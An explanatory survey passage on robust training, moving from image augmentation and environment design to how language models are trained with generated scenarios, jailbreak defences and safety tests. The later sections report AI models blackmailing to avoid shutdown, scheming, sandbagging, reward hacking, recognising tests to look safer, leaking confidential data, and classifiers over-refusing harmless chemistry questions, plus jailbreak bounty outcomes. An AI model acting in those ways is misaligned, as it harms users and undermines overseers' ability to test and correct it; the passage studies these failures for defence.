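Because the task model stays the same, it loses no accuracy on ordinary images as long as they bypass the editor. Training on generated images can reduce that accuracy, as the U-Net's higher clean error showed. But a large generative model has to run on every edited image, whereas training-time methods generate their images only once. Jadon and colleagues present the approach as a proof of principle and say it is too slow to deploy without further work.

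## Choosing cases at random, by worst result or by what can be learned

Most of the methods so far search for inputs on which the current model has a high loss. This search takes computation and can produce useless cases, such as a picture that no longer matches its label. A designer can instead draw cases at random from a wide range, or pick cases that the model gets right only some of the time. Researchers have compared these ways of choosing cases on corrupted images and in simulated environments.

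### Random mixtures of image transformations

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, alter each training image at random, without looking at the model's loss:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them in sequence. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
2. Average the three results using random weights.
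3. Blend this average with the original image, again in random proportions.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to make a second altered image.
5. Update the model to lower its loss on the original image plus λ times the disagreement between its predictions for the three images.

If the weights in step 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original makes up 40% of the blend, the three altered versions make up 30%, 18% and 12%. A long sequence of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, but blending keeps the result fairly close to the original.

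The disagreement in step 5 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the three predictions from their mean. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The mean is 0.8 and the divergence is about 0.06. It would be zero if all three predictions were identical. AugMix uses this divergence to train the model to give similar predictions for different versions of an image. TSynD uses the same formula to find images on which different versions of a model disagree.

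Hendrycks and colleagues tested four network designs on CIFAR-10-C, using 15 corruptions at five severities. The table gives averages over the four designs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| AutoAugment | 95.0 | 74.0 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 76.5 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 87.5 |

AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.5 points without lowering it on clean images. Adversarial training raised it by less than 2 points on corrupted images and lowered it by almost 12 on clean ones. However, this tested only one kind of adversary, which makes small changes to pixel values, and most of the corruptions in the test are unlike those changes.

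For one network, random sequences of operations alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 73.1% to 83.0%, which is 63% of AugMix's gain. Adding the blending raised it to 86.9%, and then adding the disagreement term raised it to 88.8%. AutoAugment, which searches for the set of operations that performs best on a task, reached only 76.1%. On ImageNet-C, though, AutoAugment did better than random sequences of the same operations.

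Scores on ImageNet-C are errors relative to those of an older network, AlexNet, which scores 100. AugMix lowered the score from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The network with AugMix trained for 180 passes through the data, apparently longer than the ordinary network, which may explain some of the improvement on clean images. Combining AugMix with images repainted in other styles lowered the ImageNet-C score further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

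### Searching over attributes

An adversary can also choose the settings of a transformation. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, assume that the designer knows which attributes may change, such as the angle of an object, but not by how much. Their stated objective is

minimise over θ the average over training examples of [the maximum over α̂ of ℓ(θ; x_α̂, y)]

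Here α̂ is a set of attributes within a distance ε of the original image's attributes, and x_α̂ is the image with those attributes. The true process that forms images is unavailable, so the method uses a differentiable substitute. It uses a geometric formula for rotation, shifting and scaling, and a generative adversarial network, trained on the same images, for an object's shape or material.

The algorithm departs from the objective by adjusting the attributes to *lower* the classification loss, while rewarding distance from the original image in both the network's features and the attributes. The search therefore favours images that differ from the original but are still classified correctly by the network. This helps preserve the label, but it means the method searches more for varied images than for failures.

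A large reward for distance can still make the label invalid. In one experiment, each training image showed a single object and the task was to name its colour. When the reward was too large, the generator produced images with two objects of different colours.

On handwritten digits that were randomly rotated, shifted and resized, accuracy was 21.9% with ordinary training, 39.4% with training on samples from a generative model that had learned from such transformations, and 41.4% with the attribute search. Gokhale and colleagues did not test training with randomly chosen transformations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search.

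These CIFAR-10-C results are for the highest severity only, so they are not comparable with AugMix's. The attributes here were the strengths of a Gaussian blur and of added Gaussian noise.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| Search over blur | 91.3 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 49.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 |
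| Search over noise | 90.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Search over both | 89.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 72.3 |

Gokhale and colleagues report that their method beats M-ADA and the method of Volpi and colleagues. However, their scores for those two methods match the ones from M-ADA's original experiments, where the ordinary network was about 10 points less accurate than in Gokhale and colleagues' experiments. M-ADA improved on its own baseline by 9.5 points, more than the 5.9-point improvement from Gokhale and colleagues' method.

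### When training transformations resemble the benchmark

Gokhale and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, which is also in CIFAR-10-C's noise category. Accuracy in that category rose by 17 points when training included noise and by 4 points when it used blur alone. Much of the 17-point gain may come from training on nearly the same corruption, so it is weak evidence about corruptions that a designer did not anticipate.

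However, resemblance between training and test corruptions does not explain all of the gains. Training on blur raised accuracy on weather corruptions by almost 8 points, slightly more than on the blur category.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by removing every operation that overlapped with the benchmark, including changes of contrast, colour and brightness. They also added no noise or blur in training and removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment. They cite earlier findings that networks tend to memorise the specific distortions they are trained on, and that training on some blurs can fail to help with others. Removing the overlap makes AugMix's results better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, although the designers still knew which benchmark they would use.

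### Randomising a simulator

A simulator can vary things that are hard to change in a photograph, such as the position of the camera or the friction of a surface, and it supplies exact labels. Domain randomisation trains a model on many randomly chosen versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will look like one more version.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used domain randomisation to train a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, they randomised the objects' positions, the lighting, the camera's position and angle, and the number of irrelevant objects. Every surface had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, with no attempt at realism.

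The network's average error on real images was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Some kinds of variety mattered much more than others. With 10,000 training images, real-world performance fell sharply when there were fewer than 1,000 different textures. When Tobin and colleagues removed the irrelevant objects from training, the error on scenes that contained such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Removing the random image noise made almost no difference.

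The ranges also depended on knowledge of the real setup. The simulated camera stayed within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a point that roughly matched the real camera's position. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes such matching as the usual first step, so that random variation around the simulator can cover the real system. The designer must therefore still choose an uncertainty set when drawing cases at random.

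### Widening the ranges as the model improves

Automatic domain randomisation makes part of the choice of cases during training. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used it to train a controller for a robot hand by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

Training starts in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand. Every randomised property, such as friction, has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. From time to time, the procedure sets one property to one of its limits, draws the others at random and measures the agent's performance. If the average over several such tests is above a threshold, the procedure moves that limit outwards. If the average is below a second, lower threshold, it moves the limit inwards. The rest of the time, the agent trains on random draws from the current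 ranges.

Suppose friction ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and the thresholds are 10 and 20 successes. If the agent averages 25 successes at a friction of 1.1, the procedure raises the upper limit to, say, 1.15. The uncertainty set therefore grows only as fast as the agent learns to handle it.

OpenAI tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. The score was the average number of successes in a row, up to 50. The simulated tests used the hand-chosen ranges, and each controller had ten trials on the real hand.

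| Ranges used in training | Training time | Score in simulation | Score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest run | Longer | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With equal training time, the controller trained with automatic ranges did slightly worse in simulation than the one trained with hand-chosen ranges, but about five times as well on the real hand. The controller with hand-chosen ranges had an advantage in simulation because the test used the same distribution it had trained on. The score of 32.0 reflects more training and computation as well as wider ranges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wider ranges.

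An older controller trained with hand-chosen ranges originally scored 18.8 on the real hand, but only 4.0 when OpenAI retested it after changes to the robot and its setup.

Agents also learned faster when the ranges started small than when OpenAI fixed them from the beginning. The wider the fixed ranges, the longer the agents took to learn.

Accuracy in simulation can be a poor predictor of accuracy on real images. When trained without randomisation, the network that estimated the Rubik's cube's position from camera images had an orientation error of 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

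### Regret and unsolvable environments

Random draws rarely produce complicated structures. Blocks scattered at random on a grid, for example, are unlikely to form a maze. An adversary could build mazes, but if its objective is to minimise the agent's return (the total reward the agent collects), it can wall off the goal instead. The agent then learns nothing because no action leads to a reward.

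Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose choosing environments by regret instead:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

Consider three environments:

| Environment | Agent's return | Best return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

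A search for the highest regret selects a hard environment where the agent has the most room to improve, rather than the impossible one that a search for the lowest return would select.

Using regret would also change the answer in the earlier forecasting example. The robust forecast there was 0.3, partly because outcomes with that probability are harder to predict. Regret subtracts the loss that no forecast could avoid, so the best forecast becomes 0.2, the midpoint of the range from 0.1 to 0.3.

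Dennis and colleagues link these choices to older rules for deciding under ignorance. Random selection corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, selection by lowest return to Wald's maximin rule, and selection by regret to a rule by Savage. They prove that minimising the worst regret produces an agent that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such an agent exists and every success is worth clearly more than every failure.

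Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one:

1. An adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the agent, the goal and then one obstacle at a time on a grid.
2. The main agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return.
4. Update the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate and the main agent to lower it, then return to step 1.

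An impossible environment gives both agents a return of zero, so the adversary gains nothing from it. If faster solutions get a higher return, the adversary does best with the easiest environments that only the antagonist can solve, and it has to make them harder as the main agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a lowest-return adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 18% of attempts, and both other groups in 0%.

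In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the limit on the adversary's strength rose during training. Once that limit was high enough, the adversary trained to minimize return kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

### Why regret is hard to estimate

True regret depends on the best possible agent for each environment, which is usually unknown. PAIRED's antagonist is only another learner, so it may score below that agent. If it also gets 0.3 in the hard environment and 1.0 in the easy one, the estimated regrets are 0, 0 and 0.1, and the adversary picks the easy environment.

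Later methods mostly dropped the trained adversary. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random environments, or levels, scores each one and trains repeatedly on those with the highest scores. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels. A common score estimates regret as the highest return the agent has had on a level minus the return it currently predicts. If an agent always gets the maximum return of 1.0 but predicts 0.6, the score is 0.4, even though the true regret is zero.

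In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked which levels these scores select. Their main test was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers around obstacles using distance readings. The score based on the highest past return did not correlate with how useful a level was for learning, but correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its returns badly because it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

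### Selecting what the agent sometimes solves

They replace regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Here p is how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent's returns in the table above are success rates, the impossible environment scores 0, the hard one 0.21 and the easy one 0.09, so this rule also selects the hard one.

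Regret and learnability can rank environments differently. If an environment has a best return of 0.9 but the agent always fails, its regret is 0.9 and its learnability is zero. Selecting by learnability therefore postpones such a task until the agent starts to succeed occasionally. If success depends on a coin toss, learnability is at its maximum although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit the method to environments without randomness, where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

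Sampling For Learnability (SFL) periodically runs the current agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability scores. The agent then trains on these levels, in some settings mixed with new random ones. The next table describes the levels each method stored in single-agent experiments, averaged over training.

| Levels | Agent's success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
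| All random levels sampled by SFL | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Kept by PLR | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Kept by ACCEL | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Kept by SFL | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The levels that PLR and ACCEL kept were hardly more learnable than random ones, and the agent could already solve most of them.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every level. They then reran each agent on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first runs would not distort the result. This is a form of the CVaR measure used for reweighting.

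SFL had the highest success rates on the worst levels of JaxNav, the maze task Minigrid, and XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary. It also did best with four robots in JaxNav, where the older methods did no better than training on random levels. In single-robot JaxNav, average success over all levels was similar for every method, so SFL's advantage was mainly on hard cases. On Minigrid mazes designed by people, most methods performed about equally well.

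An additional experiment selected levels by 1 − p, which is close to regret in a solvable JaxNav level because the best possible success rate there is 1. This worked about as well as SFL when the pool contained only solvable levels. It did badly without that restriction, because unsolvable levels also have p = 0 and so get the highest score. The older methods therefore seem to be weak because of how they estimate regret, rather than because regret is a bad goal.

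SFL's extra runs took little time in these experiments because the simulators run thousands of levels in parallel and the runs need no gradients. They could take much longer on a slow simulator or a physical robot. The 10,000 test levels came from the same kind of random generator as the training levels, so they measure performance on rare hard cases more than on new kinds of environment.

### Scenarios from learned generators

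Rutherford and colleagues note that random generation may seldom produce a valid level when the range of possible environments is vast. A generator trained on realistic scenes can narrow the search. Robotics researchers have tried this using a VAE to generate scenes for a simulated robot, which plans a path to a goal from an image of obstacles. The search changed each scene's code to raise the cost of following the planned path, while penalizing large changes from the original code. Like 3D-Learning, the method targets bad decisions rather than prediction errors. Moving an obstacle can change the correct path, so these scenes need new labels.

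Without extra data, the robot collided in 585 of 2,200 test scenes where obstacles were larger and closer than in training. Randomly changing the training images reduced collisions to 489, and training on adversarial scenes reduced them to 422. The random changes therefore achieved about 59% of the reduction that adversarial scenes did. On ordinary test scenes, the robot collided in 334 cases after adversarial training and 314 after training on additional ordinary scenes, so searching for adversarial scenes helped only under the shift.

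A world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, could supply whole environments. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that world models might provide more practice runs than the original simulator allows, but did not test this. Errors in the world model could distort the selection of cases. If the model predicts a reward that the real environment would never give, a search for high regret may keep selecting that situation, and the agent will learn behaviour that fails outside the model.

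## Generated test situations in the training of language models

Language models can write training situations for other language models. If a developer wants a chatbot to refuse requests about weapons, or an AI agent to be honest while it manages a company's email, another model can write thousands of requests or workplace scenarios that call for this behaviour. Real users and workplaces will differ from the generated ones, so the behaviour may not carry over.

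### The loop with a language model as generator

The five-step training loop takes this form:

1. Developers write down how the model should behave and which topics to cover.
2. A generator, itself a language model, writes prompts or agent tasks on those topics. An agent task gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a simulated email account, and lets it act over many steps.
3. The model in training responds.
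4. A grader, usually another language model with a list of criteria, scores the responses.
5. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, or teaches the model to imitate corrected versions of the bad ones. The generator can then write more situations like those that went badly, and the loop returns to step 3.

The written specification, the topic list and the range of situations the generator can produce together replace the uncertainty set. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave their generator a description of one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, and one of 12 domains, such as law. Each of the 180 possible combinations can produce many conversations. The set has no radius, and distance between texts would be a poor way to limit it because changing one word of a request can reverse the right answer.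 It is also impossible to compute the worst case over everything the generator might write. Generating more samples won't help if the generator never produces a certain kind of situation.

The grader supplies the labels, so its mistakes teach the model the wrong behaviour, much as a picture that doesn't match its label misleads an image classifier. Training mainly on failures makes this worse. For example, a grader might reject 90% of bad responses and 2% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 responses are bad, it rejects 90 bad responses and 18 good ones, so 17% of the rejected responses are good. Once training has reduced the bad responses to 10, it rejects 9 bad responses and about 20 good ones, so 69% of the rejected responses are good. Further training on them mostly teaches the model to avoid good responses.

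### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used generated text to defend them against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to reveal information it should withhold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They left the main model unchanged and trained one classifier that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

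The training data came from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues removed accidental refusals, then varied the remaining text by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques.

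Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks. Many of the attacks graded as successful had produced an answer that did not address the harmful question. Labelling these as harmful added noise to the training data and made the classifiers worse. Even attacks that passed a stricter check for harmful content made the classifiers refuse too many harmless prompts. They therefore kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with what an unguarded model would say. A later version left out the generated attacks and the harmless questions written to balance them, because those questions were too similar to the harmful categories.

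For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only ordinary safety training and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers. (The first figure is low because testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get past the classifiers.)

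However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so robustness results mean little without the refusal rate. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, corresponds here to lost in-distribution accuracy.

The improved version used smaller classifiers, more training data and many more harmless categories. Its constitution covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data.

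| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks without classifiers | 86% |
| Successful jailbreaks with classifiers | Under 5% |
| Added refusals, ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added refusals, users' chemistry questions | 3.4 percentage points |
| False alarms, general chemistry exam questions (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| False alarms, graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |
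| Added computation | 23.7% |

The false-alarm rate was low on average but much higher for chemists, just as average accuracy can hide errors on a rare group. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers had fewer false alarms on chemistry questions, which suggests that limited knowledge of chemistry caused some of the false alarms.

Generated harmless examples mattered as much as harmful ones. Including the harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40%, because a clearer boundary between the two let the classifiers block more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also used the same loop against over-refusal, by finding the topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

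The 5% figure may be somewhat optimistic. Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to block as many jailbreaks in their attack dataset as possible, within limits on false alarms, and may have used the held-out attacks to do so. A fixed set of attacks also cannot adapt to the defence as a person can. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

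### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, identified attacks that worked because the output classifier received the answer without the question. They replaced both classifiers with one that evaluates the whole exchange. This used 50% more compute than the old system, so they added a first check that needs less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of signals that the main model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

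In the next table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew out answers to more than five of the test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Added computation (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals of real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
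| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the old system still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and would have found at most one about 12% of the time by chance. The payments and test questions also changed between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

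Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own copy of the old system had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds.

### Training on situations that resemble the test

An agent has to choose its own actions, not just recognise harmful text as a guard classifier does. Anthropic had found that its models and others sometimes did serious harm in fictional workplace scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried several kinds of generated training data to prevent this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

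The researchers began with tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They used a language model to judge the transcripts and kept about 10,000 in which the AI did not take the unethical option. For a second dataset, they instructed the model to reason about its ethics and values while responding, then deleted the instruction before training. The third dataset used a different situation, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice.

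| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in three test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Similarity to the test mattered less than the quality of the responses. The advice data matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although the AI in those conversations had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Selecting the test-like transcripts with Anthropic's usual preference model, which scores responses during training, worked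 even worse than selecting them with the judge. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations, so its scores acted like unreliable labels.

Training on the advice data also gave the best result in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training directly on the test risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

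### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If training raises that share to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of real situations. Training on generated scenarios could easily teach a model to recognise tests, because the scenarios tend to share features that are uncommon in real work, such as a tidy moral dilemma with all the evidence readily available.

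This confound is a particular problem for tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for such behaviour, and OpenAI studied training against it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The study's agent tests check for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately performing badly. A model that learned to recognise these tests could take fewer covert actions in them without becoming more honest elsewhere.

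Recognising a scenario as fiction can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. Their experiments used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, but they could still notice that a scenario looked artificial.

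More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes a test built from anonymised ChatGPT conversations, in which the model writes the next reply and another model checks its reasoning for signs of deception. But OpenAI warns that training on documents about AI behaviour might make models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved, and recommends that future work measure this.

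### Carrying over to situations of a different kind

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes three ways a held-out test can differ from the training situations. The test can use new scenarios of the same type, a different domain, or a different format, such as an agent task instead of a chat.

The best evidence for transfer between domains comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained one model with 5% of its usual reinforcement learning data replaced by their generated conversations, and another for the same amount on only the usual data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average score was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

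In another run, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests gives the model impossible coding tasks, which it can pass only by cheating. The model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

These gains seem to have come from the grading criteria. Jagadeesh and colleagues found significant improvement on seven of ten representative tests when they rewarded the intended traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. When prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the model trained for these traits also dropped less in its average score on health tests, by 0.12 compared with 0.25 for the model with ordinary training.

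Good behaviour learned in chats often carries over less well to agent tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the effects of training a model against successful attacks did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. Varying the format of the training data can help. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tests by adding tool descriptions to such chats, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request.

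OpenAI's results on generated documents were mostly negative. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had reported that training on documents about well-behaved AIs made models behave better, and that documents about badly behaved AIs made them behave worse. OpenAI repeated the experiment with a larger model, using 230,000 documents of one kind or the other before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On most chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and both models did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. The three models' average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. The documents may simply have made the topic of AI behaviour more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

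Training on documents has worked better in other studies. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents discussing a model's written specification changed what it learned from later training on good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. OpenAI's models had no safety training after the documents, which may partly explain why the documents affected them so weakly.

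A model can also appear to have learned a belief that does not influence its later training. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and models that learn it sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether teaching models beliefs through generated documents could prevent this. The models passed behavioural tests of the intended beliefs, but learning to hack rewards still increased their misbehaviour elsewhere. Training on the documents also increased misbehaviour before any reward hacking.

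Generated situations can also spread unwanted behaviour. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on generated records of agents at work, some of which contained hostile acts such as shutting down another agent's process. In separate tests, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. Dixit concludes that filtering by the agents' actions is not enough, because tendencies of the model that wrote the records can survive the filter and appear later as a different kind of misbehaviour.

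## Why robustness can cost accuracy on the original distribution

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than one with ordinary training. There are four main explanations for such losses. The most robust predictor may differ from the most accurate one, as in the earlier worked example, where their forecasts were 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Robust training may need more data than the designer has. The network may be too small, or training may fail to find a good solution. Some generated cases may also have wrong labels. Adding data or enlarging the network should have different effects depending on the explanation, so experiments can help to separate them.

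| Cause of the lost accuracy | Would more real data help? | Would a larger network help? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and accurate predictors differ | No | No |
| Too little data | Yes | Not by itself |
| Limited capacity or poor optimisation | Not by itself | Often |
| Wrong labels on generated cases | No | No |

### Useful features that an attack can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features each have a normal distribution whose mean is a small multiple of y.

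Suppose there are 100 independent weak features, each with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label y only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 also has mean 0.3y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100 = 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attack that can change every feature by 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.3y to −0.3y. Their average then has the same sign as y only 0.13% of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, whose original value is always 1 or −1.

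| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87 | 0.13 |
| Strong feature alone | 95 | 95 |

Combining the features differently does not avoid the conflict. When the strong feature is right, an attacked input looks exactly like an ordinary input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy errs on only 1% of ordinary data, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It classifies an attacked input correctly only if it misclassifies the matching ordinary input, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with ordinary error e has robust accuracy of at most 19e. More training data would not change this limit, because it comes from the true distribution.

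Real images may contain similar features. Tsipras and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained normally on MNIST gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. They also note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people don't notice. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists predictive but fragile features among the main explanations for the trade-off.

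### Gaussian data and distributional adversaries

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) study an adversary that can move the whole test distribution within a Wasserstein ball. They assume unlimited training data, so a shortage of data cannot explain any trade-off they find.

Their simplest case is linear regression with squared error. The adversary can move the inputs but not the labels, and the root-mean-square distance it moves them is at most ε. The worst-case error is then

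worst-case error = (√(ordinary error) + ε‖θ‖)²

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. Moving an input by a distance d changes the prediction by at most ‖θ‖d, so the root-mean-square error can rise by at most ε‖θ‖. The adversary achieves this by moving inputs furthest where the error is already largest.

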